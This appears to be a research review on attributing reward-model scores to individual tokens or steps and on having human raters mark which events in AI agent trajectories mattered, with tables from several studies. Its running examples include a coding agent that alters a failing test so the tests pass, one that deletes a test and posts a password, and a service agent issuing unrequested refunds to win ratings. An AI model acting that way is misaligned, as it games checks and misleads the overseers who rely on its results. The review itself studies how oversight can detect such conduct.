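A reward model can also give its judgment in words. In *TEXT2GRAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a model to write a short critique of a response and then quote its good and poor spans. Tokens in good spans get +1, tokens in poor spans get −1, and the rest get 0. In one example, the critique explains that a program fails to check both ways of joining two strings, and the model then quotes the faulty loop.

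The quoted spans are themselves the reward, with no separate score to divide, so the attribution can't misdescribe how the reward is distributed over the text. Whether it describes what people care about depends on the training data, which in the main experiments came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. GPT-4o reasoned about each response, wrote a critique and picked the spans. The reward model learned to imitate that output, so the spans it quotes aren't evidence of what drove any particular rater's choice.

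For each of three datasets, Wang and colleagues asked three annotators with relevant expertise to judge whether the spans in 100 outputs were correct and whether the critique justified them. The table shows the annotators' approval rates and how closely the model matched GPT-4o's choice of poor tokens. Precision is the share of tokens the model marked as poor that GPT-4o had also marked, and recall is the share of GPT-4o's poor tokens that the model found.

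| Task | Human approval | Precision on poor tokens | Recall on poor tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 94% | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 86% | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Open-ended questions | 82% | 0.46 | 0.22 |

On open-ended questions, the model missed 78% of the tokens that GPT-4o marked as poor, and most of the tokens it did mark were ones GPT-4o had not. People still approved of 82% of what it marked. Perhaps many spans in a long answer deserve criticism, so two reasonable selections may overlap little. But the annotators saw each selection beside a critique that argued for it, and they could approve a selection without noticing what it left out. The approval rates are therefore good evidence that the spans are plausible, but weaker evidence that those spans would have decided a person's preference. This is a reason to have raters highlight spans themselves.

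The high figure for code is still encouraging. A bug has a location, and the labeling prompt for GPT-4o included test results. An auditor could reasonably use such a model to find faults in an agent's code, but finding what a rater noticed in that code is a different task.

### What better training shows

Developers' main evidence for these methods is that language models learn better with them. This improvement may mean that the divided reward gives credit to the right tokens and steps.

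P2T has the most useful results for testing this inference. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, with several versions of the reward and measured its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. They started with a reward for the correctness of the final answer. They then added a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and gave every token in a step that step's score. The full method gives token $i$ in step $s$ a reward of

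$$r_i = R_s + \eta \, \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j \in s} |I_j|} \, R_s$$

where $R_s$ is the step's score and $\eta$ is 0.5 by default.

| Reward during training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0 |
| Step scores added, spread evenly within each step | 50.6 |
| Step scores added, with token attribution | 53.8 |
| As above, but using the sign of each attribution | 52.6 |
| Null token: average of the vocabulary's embeddings | 52.5 |
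| Null token: all zeros | 51.4 |
| Null token: the marker that ends a turn | 50.3 |

The last three rows use the full method but replace the default null token, the model's padding token, with a different one. Token attribution contributed 3.2 of the 5.8 points gained, so the extra reward model alone doesn't explain the improvement.

But training can succeed even if the credit is in the wrong places. Only the total matters, as with preference labels. A developer could even divide a score of 2 over three tokens as 5, −4, 1, and a language model that maximizes total reward should still prefer the same responses. The general result concerns potential-based shaping, which adds a reward of the form

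$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

at each step, where $\Phi$ is a number attached to the text so far. Over a whole response, the intermediate terms cancel and leave only the difference between the end and the start. Koo and colleagues set $\Phi$ to the running sum of the attributions and conclude that additive attributions, including Shapley values and LIME, leave the optimal policy unchanged. (A policy is the rule by which the language model picks its next token.) Chan and colleagues make the same argument for attention, and Li and colleagues for prefix differences, whose total differs from the original only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

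This is reassuring for developers, since a bad division won't change what the best behavior is. But it doesn't help an auditor, because the argument only requires the shares to add up correctly and would hold even if commas received all the credit.

Dividing the score can still affect how quickly and reliably the model learns good behavior. Some of that benefit comes from having rewards throughout the response. Chan and colleagues tested this by also spreading the score evenly over all tokens, which adds no information about which tokens mattered. The table shows the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

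| Task | Reward at the end only | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

In dialogue, splitting the reward evenly achieved about 86% of the improvement that splitting it by attention did over giving it all at the end. Comparing attention only with the reward at the end would therefore greatly overstate how much the attention weights helped.

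Li and colleagues tested more directly how accurate a division has to be. They added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last token to keep the total the same. Even when the noise was as large as the normal variation among a response's token rewards, training on the noisy rewards still beat training on a single reward at the end. Rewards that noisy would correlate at only about 0.7 with the original division. So a division can be substantially wrong and still useful, though they didn't test replacing it with pure noise.

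The methods' ranking in training also varies by experiment and by metric. Attention Based Credit helped in Chan and colleagues' experiments, but on a question-answering dataset, Li and colleagues got an average reward of 1.455 with ordinary training, −0.428 with Attention Based Credit and 3.475 with prefix differences. On another dataset, Koo and colleagues found attention ahead of Shapley values and LIME by average reward (6.24 against 5.91 and 5.86), but behind both by win rate against the starting model (51.4% against 54.0% and 54.4%). These conflicting results suggest that training success is a poor measure of how well a method locates what matters.

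A comparison in *TEXT2GRAD* supports the same conclusion. For summaries, Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's spans with spans based on human feedback. The resulting summaries scored 0.286 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human-written reference summaries, while those produced with GPT-4o's spans scored 0.291. The difference is small, but an auditor who chose between the two sets of spans by training results would have no reason to pick the ones based on human feedback.

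Comparing attributions with an even split gives a good reply to these objections. An even split has the same total and provides rewards just as often, so if attributions do better, their placement must carry some information. The film reviews support this strongly, with 8.32 for attention and 6.60 for the even split. P2T's 3.2 points support it too, although the comparison is less clean. P2T's token rewards don't add up to the step's score, so the result about optimal policies doesn't cover it, and the attributions slightly increase the total. In a step of 100 tokens, the even version gives $100R_s$ in total, and P2T adds a further $0.5R_s$, distributed according to the attributions.

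Such a small addition has a surprisingly large effect. Wu and colleagues don't report a test that gives the same extra reward to randomly chosen tokens, which would show how much depends on choosing the right ones. Their null-token results are the nearest substitute, since changing the null token changes only which tokens get the extra reward. Accuracy ranged from 50.3 to 53.8, so placement evidently matters to training. The worst null token did slightly worse than the even split. Wu and colleagues suggest that the end-of-turn marker is a bad null token because it is closely tied to whether a response is complete, which affects the reward model's judgment.

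This range is also a problem for auditors, because the same reward model and text can produce different attributions depending on the substitute. An auditor also needs the signs of the attributions, but the version that trained best did not use them. Accuracy fell from 53.8 to 52.6 when the rewards included the signs, which Wu and colleagues think may be because the positive and negative terms were unbalanced within steps.

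The attributions may also contain information about the reward model rather than about people. When Koo and colleagues examined how their methods divided one response's score, almost all of the methods still gave importance to the token that ends the response. They suspect this is because the reward model learns to produce its score at that token. A rater is unlikely to have preferred a response because of that token. Researchers can test whether attributions at least describe the reward model correctly by changing the input, without training anything.

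P2T's gains are especially weak evidence about human preferences. Its process reward models score whether steps in a solution are sound, mostly in mathematics, and the benchmarks check whether the final answers are right. It makes sense to penalize a token that introduces an error whether or not a person would have noticed the error. Chan and colleagues' summary and dialogue tasks are closer to the auditor's problem, because those reward models learned from preference data. On those tasks, attention beat the even split by 0.15 and 0.11, though the difference for summaries was within the margin of error.

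## The case for asking raters to mark the events

An overseer who has just judged a trajectory can also say which steps mattered. They have already read the record, which is the slow part, so marking those steps should add little time. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports the added time for long AI answers. Raters took 419 seconds on average to choose the better of two answers, and 455 seconds when they also highlighted good and bad passages.

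An event mark is a rater's explicit statement that a step or span mattered to the judgment, and it provides information that a preference label lacks. A choice between two segments provides at most one bit, and it constrains only their total rewards. Picking out one step from a segment of 50 provides up to $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits, all about individual steps. A mark also records one rater's judgment of one trajectory, whereas a reward model usually pools the judgments of many people. If half the raters object to an agent's altered test and the other half to its tone, the model's attributions may not match any individual rater's concerns.

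Unlike attribution methods, people can object to something the agent never did, which has no step to attach a number to. They can also say what ought to count. In the invented coding case, the rater's mark on the test run was wrong as an account of what influenced their rating, but it may be right as a statement that agents should run the tests. An auditor needs to ask separately what influenced the rating and what ought to count, because a mark alone doesn't show which the rater had in mind.

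### What raters see and what they record

The simplest form of marking is a binary label on each time step. *Tell me why* proposes a method in which a rater sees two segments, picks the better one and selects the steps in each that were essential to the choice. This records the preference and a list of zeros and ones for each segment, but not whether a marked step counted for or against the agent.

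Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, ask about features instead of steps. Their participants compared two simulated drives by an autonomous car and then answered, "Which feature is most responsible for the difference in your preference" between them? The car's reward had seven features, including its speed and its distance from other cars. Basu and colleagues model the answer as

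$$P(f) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\theta_f\,|\Phi_f(A)-\Phi_f(B)|\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big(\beta\,\theta_i\,|\Phi_i(A)-\Phi_i(B)|\big)}$$

Here $\Phi_f(A)$ is the total amount of feature $f$ in drive A, $\theta_f$ is the weight the person gives that feature, and $\beta$ measures how reliably people answer. If two features contribute 2 and 1 to the difference and $\beta$ is 1, the person names the larger one with probability 0.73. The formula assumes that people's errors are random, so the car would learn the wrong weights from someone who consistently named safety when they had chosen based on speed.

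Ten participants answered 20 comparisons without the feature question and 20 with it. In new traffic scenes, they chose the car trained with the feature answers 74% of the time. The extra question helped, but participants had to give two answers per query. The question is limited as an auditing tool because raters can only name features on the list, and each feature describes a whole drive rather than an event in it.

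A third form records a value at every moment. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had annotators move through a video of a robot arm while drawing a curve of its progress toward the goal. The curve runs from 0 to 1, with a green band at the top for success. One person can label hundreds of frames per minute. If the robot drops a block, the curve falls, so the record shows when the event happened, whether it helped or hurt, and roughly by how much. Annotators agreed closely about which frames in an episode were better but often disagreed about the scale, so Cabi and colleagues trained their reward model mainly on the order of frames within each episode.

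They note that sketching suits tasks with steady progress but would be hard to use for walking, which is repetitive, or for tasks where variable speed matters. Progress is also only one of the things overseers judge. In the coding case, altering the failing test might raise the curve, since the tests would then pass.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) had labelers mark each step of a math solution as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, easily checked and moves toward the answer. A neutral step is sound but makes no progress, and all other steps are negative. Labelers saw the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings. In the second phase of data collection, labeling stopped at the first negative step, so later steps have no labels. These labels record whether a step is right, which a careful labeler can determine without having any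 preference about the step.

Labeling steps takes more work per trajectory, but a developer may need far fewer trajectories. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) compared step labels on 16 to 47 episodes per task with whole-episode labels on 181 to 371. Whole-episode labels were enough when there were many of them, and step labels still produced good agents when successful episodes were scarce. A simulator supplied all the labels, so the comparison leaves out human error and labeling time.

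### The cause of a failure and the reason for a judgment

Some of the most careful marking of agent records concerns failures. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failures of systems in which language model agents work together. They define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success:

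$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}$$

$Z$ is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it succeeds, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the trajectory with step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. Like He and colleagues' measure of a step's effect, this definition depends on whether the task succeeds, not on whether anyone approves.

Three experts judged responsibility by reading the logs. Under their guideline, they chose the agent that should be directly responsible "in your mind", which allowed some subjectivity, and then chose that agent's mistaken step. They had to pick an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those cases until everyone was persuaded. Resolving disagreements this way is sensible when the aim is to establish a fact about the system, but it would be a mistake in an audit of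 overseers, because the differences between people are part of what the auditor wants to know.

The cause of a failure may also be far from the event that a reader reacts to. In the logs that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) examined, decisive failures in hand-built systems clustered in the early steps, where the agents planned the task and divided up the work. Such errors may not show immediately, while later failures more often involve visible signs, such as conflicting evidence. An overseer could easily mark down an agent for a contradiction at step 40 that follows from a poor plan at step 3. Step 40 would be the correct event to mark if overseers were asked what they reacted to, and step 3 if they were asked what caused the failure.

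Testing a model's step scores against failure labels doesn't show whether the scores locate what an overseer disliked. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), for example, uses 184 failed trajectories to check whether the step with the lowest reward is the labeled decisive error. A high score on that test would show that the rewards locate causes of failure, which may not be what an overseer disliked.

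Asking why an agent acted is also different from asking why someone judged the action as they did. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026) describes a customer service agent that issues a refund when a customer only asks about a late delivery. The paper's method traces the refund to the agent's memory of high ratings for earlier refunds. The customer may be delighted, in which case there is no failure or bad rating to explain. To learn what drove the customer's judgment, an auditor would have to ask about that judgment.

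### Training a reward model to agree with the marks

*Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) uses marks to change what a reward model responds to. The method adds noise to a segment 16 times and averages the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to the robot's state and action. It then adds up the absolute values within each step, which gives a saliency for the step: roughly, how quickly the reward would change if the step were slightly different. The training loss has three parts:

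$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + 0.25\,L_{\text{annotation}} + 0.23\,L_{\text{structural}}$$

The first part is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong preference. The second is a cross-entropy penalty that grows when the saliencies differ from the rater's zeros and ones. The third penalizes the sum of the saliencies, because people tend to mark only a few steps.

The experiments used three simulated robots called Walker, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with 700 comparisons of segments up to 50 steps long and 10 runs per condition. The baseline was PEBBLE, which learns from preferences alone. With an error-free simulated rater, marks raised average performance during training on all three robots, but the improvement was conclusive only on Hopper because the confidence intervals overlapped on the other two. Both methods reached the same performance in the end, so the gain was in speed. The experiments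 also simulated five kinds of flawed rater, and marks improved learning significantly in quite a few of those cases.

These experiments used simulated feedback: the preferences came from the environment's true reward, and the marks came from applying Integrated Gradients, another gradient method, to a robot controller that had already learned the task. The marks therefore show which steps were important for a competent controller, and a person watching might notice different ones. It may also be unusually easy to train a reward model to match these marks, because the method that produced them is so similar to the one that computes the model's saliency. Karalus chose simulation because it allowed many more runs than a small human study. The extra runs make the speed comparison more reliable, but simulation leaves open whether human marks would help.

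Once training has pushed a reward model's saliencies toward the rater's marks, agreement between the two is no longer independent evidence about the rater. An auditor who wants to compare attributions with marks therefore has to keep some of the marks out of training, and preferably all of them.

### What highlighted spans can do

CH-Wang and colleagues used human marks. They took documents from Yelp reviews, news, Wikipedia and research papers, had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about them, and generated two answers to each question with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. In a pilot study, three annotators explained in their own words what they liked and disliked, which produced a checklist of 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Four new annotators then highlighted passages, ticked reasons and chose the better answer.

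The resulting dataset has 277 answers with 145 liked spans and 1,303 disliked ones. To train on it, CH-Wang and colleagues gave Llama each answer and its marks and had it rewrite one disliked span at a time, from left to right. Each rewrite gives a preference pair in which the newer version is preferred. They then trained Llama directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model, and compared the results with those from training on the annotators' ordinary choices. The table shows Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

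| Training data | Pairs | Elo from human judges | Elo from an automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Ordinary choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First disliked span rewritten | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original against full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Successive rewrites, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Successive rewrites, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

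Four people made 263 comparisons. In their ratings, the best model leads the one trained on ordinary choices by 169 points, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The size of the lead is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 247 points, though the automatic judge also found a large lead. The number of pairs doesn't explain the lead, because training on the reduced sample worked almost as well.

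These results make a good case for collecting marks, but they don't establish that the marks identify what drove the annotators' choices. The successful training runs didn't use those choices, and Llama's rewriting may also have improved the answers regardless of which passages people had marked. Having Llama rewrite randomly chosen spans, or revise each answer with no marks, would show how much the marked locations contributed. The same dataset could also be used to check more directly whether annotators usually preferred the answer with fewer disliked spans.

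Annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in all, or roughly 80 words per span, so a typical mark covers a paragraph rather than a phrase. Disliked spans outnumber liked ones by nine to one. The answers may have been that poor, since a small model wrote them in response to deliberately hard questions. But if people mostly mark faults, their marks will be a weak guide to unearned approval. They might never highlight an event like the polished summary in the coding case, which raised the rater's approval.

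### How the question shapes the answer

CH-Wang and colleagues told annotators to highlight as if they were "directing someone's attention" to what they liked or disliked, so that the other person could check it quickly. That wording favors things that are easy to point to, such as a wrong date, over things like an evasive tone throughout an answer. Also, someone can dislike ten passages in an answer and still prefer it, so marking likes and dislikes doesn't show which passages decided the choice. A question closer to the definition of importance would be, "Which steps would have changed your choice if the agent had done something ordinary instead?"

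Annotators made the overall choice last, after an instruction to "think about both responses, and the annotations you made", so the marks may have influenced the choice they were supposed to explain. The timing is consistent with this. A pair of answers received about 10 highlights and 40 ticked reasons on average, more than anyone could add in 36 seconds. Annotators must have saved time elsewhere, probably because they had already partly compared the answers while working through the passages. If so, they decided differently from someone who only chooses.

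Marking errors first can influence the score, and for some purposes that is a benefit. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) have people mark the errors in a translation before scoring it from 0 to 100, to "prime" the score. Scores given after marking produced a ranking of translation systems much closer to that of an earlier campaign, in which experts had classified every error, than scores given without marking. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of marking first, though, because the people who gave only a score never marked errors.

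Kocmi and colleagues also calculated a score from the marks alone, subtracting 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. This score matched the expert ranking less well than the annotators' own scores did. The annotators' scores evidently reflected something besides the marked errors, even though the annotators had just been asked to mark every problem. The fixed penalties may explain part of the gap, since they can count one error twice and don't adjust for length.

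Basu and colleagues found a similar effect on choices. Their pilot study estimated a coefficient for how consistently people's choices followed their own reward. It was 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 when the feature question was added. If one drive is better than another by 0.5 units of reward, a person would pick it 69% of the time with comparisons alone and 94% of the time with the feature question. Participants thought the feature question had helped them compare. But the algorithm also selected different pairs when a feature question would follow, favoring drives that were easier to compare because they differed in only a few ways.

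An audit of existing labels should identify what influenced raters who weren't asked to mark events. Asking raters for their judgment before they mark events keeps the marking from influencing that judgment, but they may then construct reasons for a choice they have already made. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this safeguard against a different influence. Its raters commit to a preference, labels and a written explanation before seeing an AI-generated comparison of the two responses, and may revise their answers afterward. An auditor could similarly have raters choose before marking, or randomly assign them to mark before choosing, after choosing or not at all. If raters who marked first made different choices from those who never marked, marking would have changed the judgment.

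### Time and agreement

How long marking takes depends heavily on the question. Raters can quickly highlight what they like in an answer they have just read, but finding the cause of a failure can require an investigation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the experts sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to see whether the information was there. They spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure.

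Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa (κ), which is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Study | What people marked | Agreement or consistency | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Liked and disliked spans in long answers | κ = 0.47 on the choice, negligible on exact spans | 455 seconds per pair, against 419 without marks |
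| Tamber and colleagues | Privacy leaks and omissions in agents' actions | κ = 0.61 on the choice, 0.56 on leaks, 0.12 on omissions | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Decisive error in a failed run | 15–30% of labels uncertain at first | About 27 minutes per failure |
| Kocmi and colleagues | Errors in translations | 0.45 and 1.00 marks per segment from two groups | Faster than classifying each error |

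People agree much better about which response they prefer than about the exact passages that matter. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that their annotators weren't asked to mark everything, and that someone who missed a passage might well endorse another person's mark on it. This is plausible, and it means that the lack of a mark isn't evidence that an event didn't matter. Kocmi and colleagues' study also supports this, since one of its two groups marked more than twice as many errors as the other in the same translations. A rater who answers yes or no for each event on a short list would leave fewer events unjudged than one who highlights freely.

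Tamber and colleagues had raters answer yes or no to whether an agent's message or other action leaked private information or omitted something relevant. The dataset has 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Raters agreed about leaks nearly as well as they agreed about which response they preferred. Agreement on omissions was poor. Raters gave the same answer 75.8% of the time, but they marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting something, so two raters who marked that share at random would agree 72% of the time. The figures imply that when one rater marked an omission, a second rater did so only about 27% of the time. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, largely to the rarity of omissions. They also report that raters didn't see the agent's earlier tool calls or memories, and mostly noticed an omission when the other response contained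 the missing item. Raters can be asked about things the agent failed to do, but they need to see enough of the record to notice them.

Model-generated marks might reduce the work. For search agents, *PRO-Step* (2026) reports that its research team agreed with a language model's step labels 84% of the time on a sample of 50 trajectories. When a second, stronger model audited the labels, agreement was high on steps that gave an answer (κ = 0.82) but close to chance on reasoning steps (κ = 0.12), which were judged on whether the thinking added anything useful. Having people correct automatic marks doesn't necessarily save much time. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), expert annotators who started from automatic marks took 12% less time than those who started from nothing on Chinese-to-English translations, and 2% less on English-to-German.

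That study also compares how annotators treat their own earlier marks with how they treat other people's, which suggests a way to interpret disagreement. Overseers may disagree because they care about different things, and an audit should preserve those differences. But if a rater also rejects many of their own marks a week later, the marks are probably a poor record of anything stable.

### Eye movements as marks without words

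Eye tracking records where people look while they judge, so it needs no verbal report and can't be distorted by what raters think they ought to say. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues tracked 30 people through 1,800 choices between two AI-generated images (*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, 2026). Participants looked at the chosen image slightly longer, for 2.30 seconds compared with 2.13 for the other. A classifier predicted the choice with 76% accuracy from the last place they looked, and with 68% accuracy from their other eye movements.

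The first of these figures is less useful than it seems. Gaze moved toward the chosen image during the final second, so the last look may largely reflect a decision the person was already making. Papadopoulos and colleagues also analyzed only which image people looked at, not whether they looked at a particular flaw. Their data predict which image won, which the label already records, but don't show which part of it mattered.

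Gaze doesn't reliably distinguish approval from disapproval either. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the gaze of 24 people as they read pairs of chatbot responses one after the other. Here participants spent slightly *more* time per word on the rejected responses, though "rejected" came from the original dataset's labels, not the participants' own choices. Still, a long look may mean interest, disapproval or a difficult word. An overseer who lingered on the altered test might be alarmed or trying to read the code.

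The study also compared reading times with the attention weights of several language models. An ordinary version of Llama 3.1 generally matched people's reading better than a reward model built on Llama 3.1, so training on preferences hadn't made the model's attention more like a person's. This is a small reason not to treat human and model attention as interchangeable.

Good eye trackers are expensive, and recording people's gaze raises privacy concerns, so some researchers predict eye movements from the text instead. In *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024), adding such predictions to a reward model made it more accurate on human preference data. But the predictions depend only on the text, so, like Verma and Metcalf's attention weights, they can't reflect what a particular overseer noticed.

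## Whether an attribution describes what the reward model computes

An auditor who uses a reward model to judge which events matter to people needs attributions that accurately describe what the model computes. This is easier to check than whether the model accurately reflects people's judgments. Anyone with the reward model can score a hundred altered copies of a record, but a rater who has already read the record can't read it afresh with one event changed. It is still difficult to choose alterations that make a fair test.

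### How researchers test faithfulness

In a deletion test, researchers remove parts of an input in order of their attributions, largest first, and record how fast the output changes. An insertion test starts from an empty or neutral input and restores the parts in the same order. If the attributions are faithful, the output should change early in both tests.

Two common measures compare the output at a chosen cutoff. Let $R(x)$ be the model's score for the full input, $x_k$ the input with only the $k$ highest-ranked parts, and $x_{\setminus k}$ the input without them:

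$$\text{comprehensiveness} = R(x) - R(x_{\setminus k}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = R(x) - R(x_k)$$

Suppose a record scores 2.0. Removing its highest-ranked event lowers the score to 0.5, so comprehensiveness is 1.5. Keeping only that event lowers the score to 1.8, so sufficiency is 0.2. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are evidence that the attribution describes what the reward model computes. Both formulas assume that the top events raise the score, so an auditor would have to test events that lower it separately.

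These measures can rate a correct attribution poorly. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes a test and posts a password, removing either violation alone leaves the reward model's score unchanged, so an attribution that correctly identifies both would have a comprehensiveness of zero at $k=1$.

A broader test compares attributions with many exact interventions. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) remove random subsets of the input and predict each output by adding up the attributions of the parts that remain. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured outputs is called the linear datamodeling score. This test covers every part of the input, but it assumes that effects add up. In the record with two violations they do not, so no pair of numbers for the violations could predict the reward model's score for all four versions.

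A more basic check is to randomize the model's parameters and see whether the attribution changes. If it stays the same, it can't depend on what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this check to trained image classifiers, replacing their weights with random numbers layer by layer from the output backward. Plain gradients changed as they should, but guided backpropagation, which makes sharp and convincing pictures, hardly changed. For reward models, the check could expose a method that highlights the last step of every record regardless of what the model has learned. Passing the check shows little, since an attribution can depend on the learned weights and still be wrong.

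### Interventions the model was trained on

Madsen and colleagues call their two conditions for faithfulness agreement and validity. If an attribution predicts a change of $\hat\Delta$ in the output and the observed change is $\Delta$, agreement means that every intervention in a stated family satisfies

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

where $\xi$ is the tolerance. Validity is the requirement that training prepared the model for such interventions. An attribution is therefore faithful only relative to a family of interventions. The same numbers could be faithful for replacing one step and unfaithful for replacing two.

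Deleting a step from a trajectory can easily violate validity. If someone deletes ten frames around a robot's fall, the robot goes from upright to flat on its back in a single step, which no real robot does. If the deleted step is the one where a coding agent altered a failing test, the test later passes for no visible reason. A reward model trained only on complete records has to extrapolate to score these. Its score might drop because the record is incoherent, or rise because the record is shorter. The auditor would measure a real change in the output but learn little about how the model treats tampering.

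Madsen and colleagues address this by training the model on missing information. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing masked tokens, so its training already includes masked inputs. They work at Guide Labs, which built the model, so they have an interest in showing that explanations of ordinary models are unreliable. But their claim is fairly modest. They argue that ordinary training doesn't guarantee the two conditions, though methods applied after training can succeed.

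A developer could similarly fine-tune a reward model on trajectories with randomly masked steps, keeping the overseers' original labels. Masking would then be a valid intervention, but it would measure the effect of a step being unknown rather than the effect of it not happening. If the masked step is the one that altered the test, a good model may infer the tampering from the rest of the record and keep its score low, so the attribution would be small even though the model penalizes tampering heavily. Replacing the step with a neutral event avoids this problem, as long as the later events still make sense.

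### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention weights on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their models used an LSTM that reads the text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. The model then gives each word an attention weight $\alpha_t$ and computes its prediction from the weighted sum:

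$$\hat y = g\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $g$ converts the result into a probability.

They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word is left out. The table gives average Kendall correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The "averaging" model processes each word separately, so $h_t$ contains no information about the other words.

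| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging | Attention and leaving out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Posts about hockey | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Patients with diabetes | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

A correlation of 0.31 means that attention and leaving words out put a pair of words in the same order about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that many irrelevant words may add noise to these figures, but noise doesn't explain why the averaging model does so much better. They suspect the cause is the LSTM's mixing of context. The model computes each weight from a vector that may contain information about every word, but a heatmap displays that weight over a single word.

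They next changed the attention weights of trained models while leaving everything else alone. Shuffling the weights often barely affected the prediction. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving a classifier's prediction by no more than 0.01, and often found nearly opposite ones. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but moving the attention to "was" gave the same prediction. The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention changed the output, probably because a few words in the medical notes are enough to determine the answer.

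*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested how well attention ranks the parts a decision depends on by setting attention weights to zero in order of importance and observing how soon the decision flipped. Attention predicted these effects to some extent, but rankings that used gradients did better. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) reported a similar result from removing the words themselves. With one common form of attention, removing the word with the most attention flipped 8.4% of decisions, while removing the word ranked highest by attention multiplied by its gradient flipped 11.7%.

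Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights, which Jain and Wallace had set by hand, separately for each input, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention may provide *an* explanation even if others exist, and they proposed four tests.

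The simplest test fixes all the attention weights at equal values and retrains the model. On news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights had added almost nothing and there was no point in interpreting them. On diabetes data, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test retrains the model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies from that change alone. It varied little on short film-review sentences but considerably for patients without diabetes.

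Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions but uses different attention weights. They succeeded on all four datasets they tried. On film reviews, the adversary's F1 score was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, although its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. That difference is large, though smaller than the one Jain and Wallace produced by setting the weights by hand.

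The last test gives fixed attention weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its context. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
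| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights are not arbitrary, since another model can use them. But this test measures whether the highlighted words are useful for the task, and the LSTM may have depended on different ones. This could mislead an auditor, because an explanation that highlights the words that ought to matter is plausible even if the LSTM didn't use them. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves conclude that their adversarial models should give pause to anyone who wants one true account of a model from its attention.

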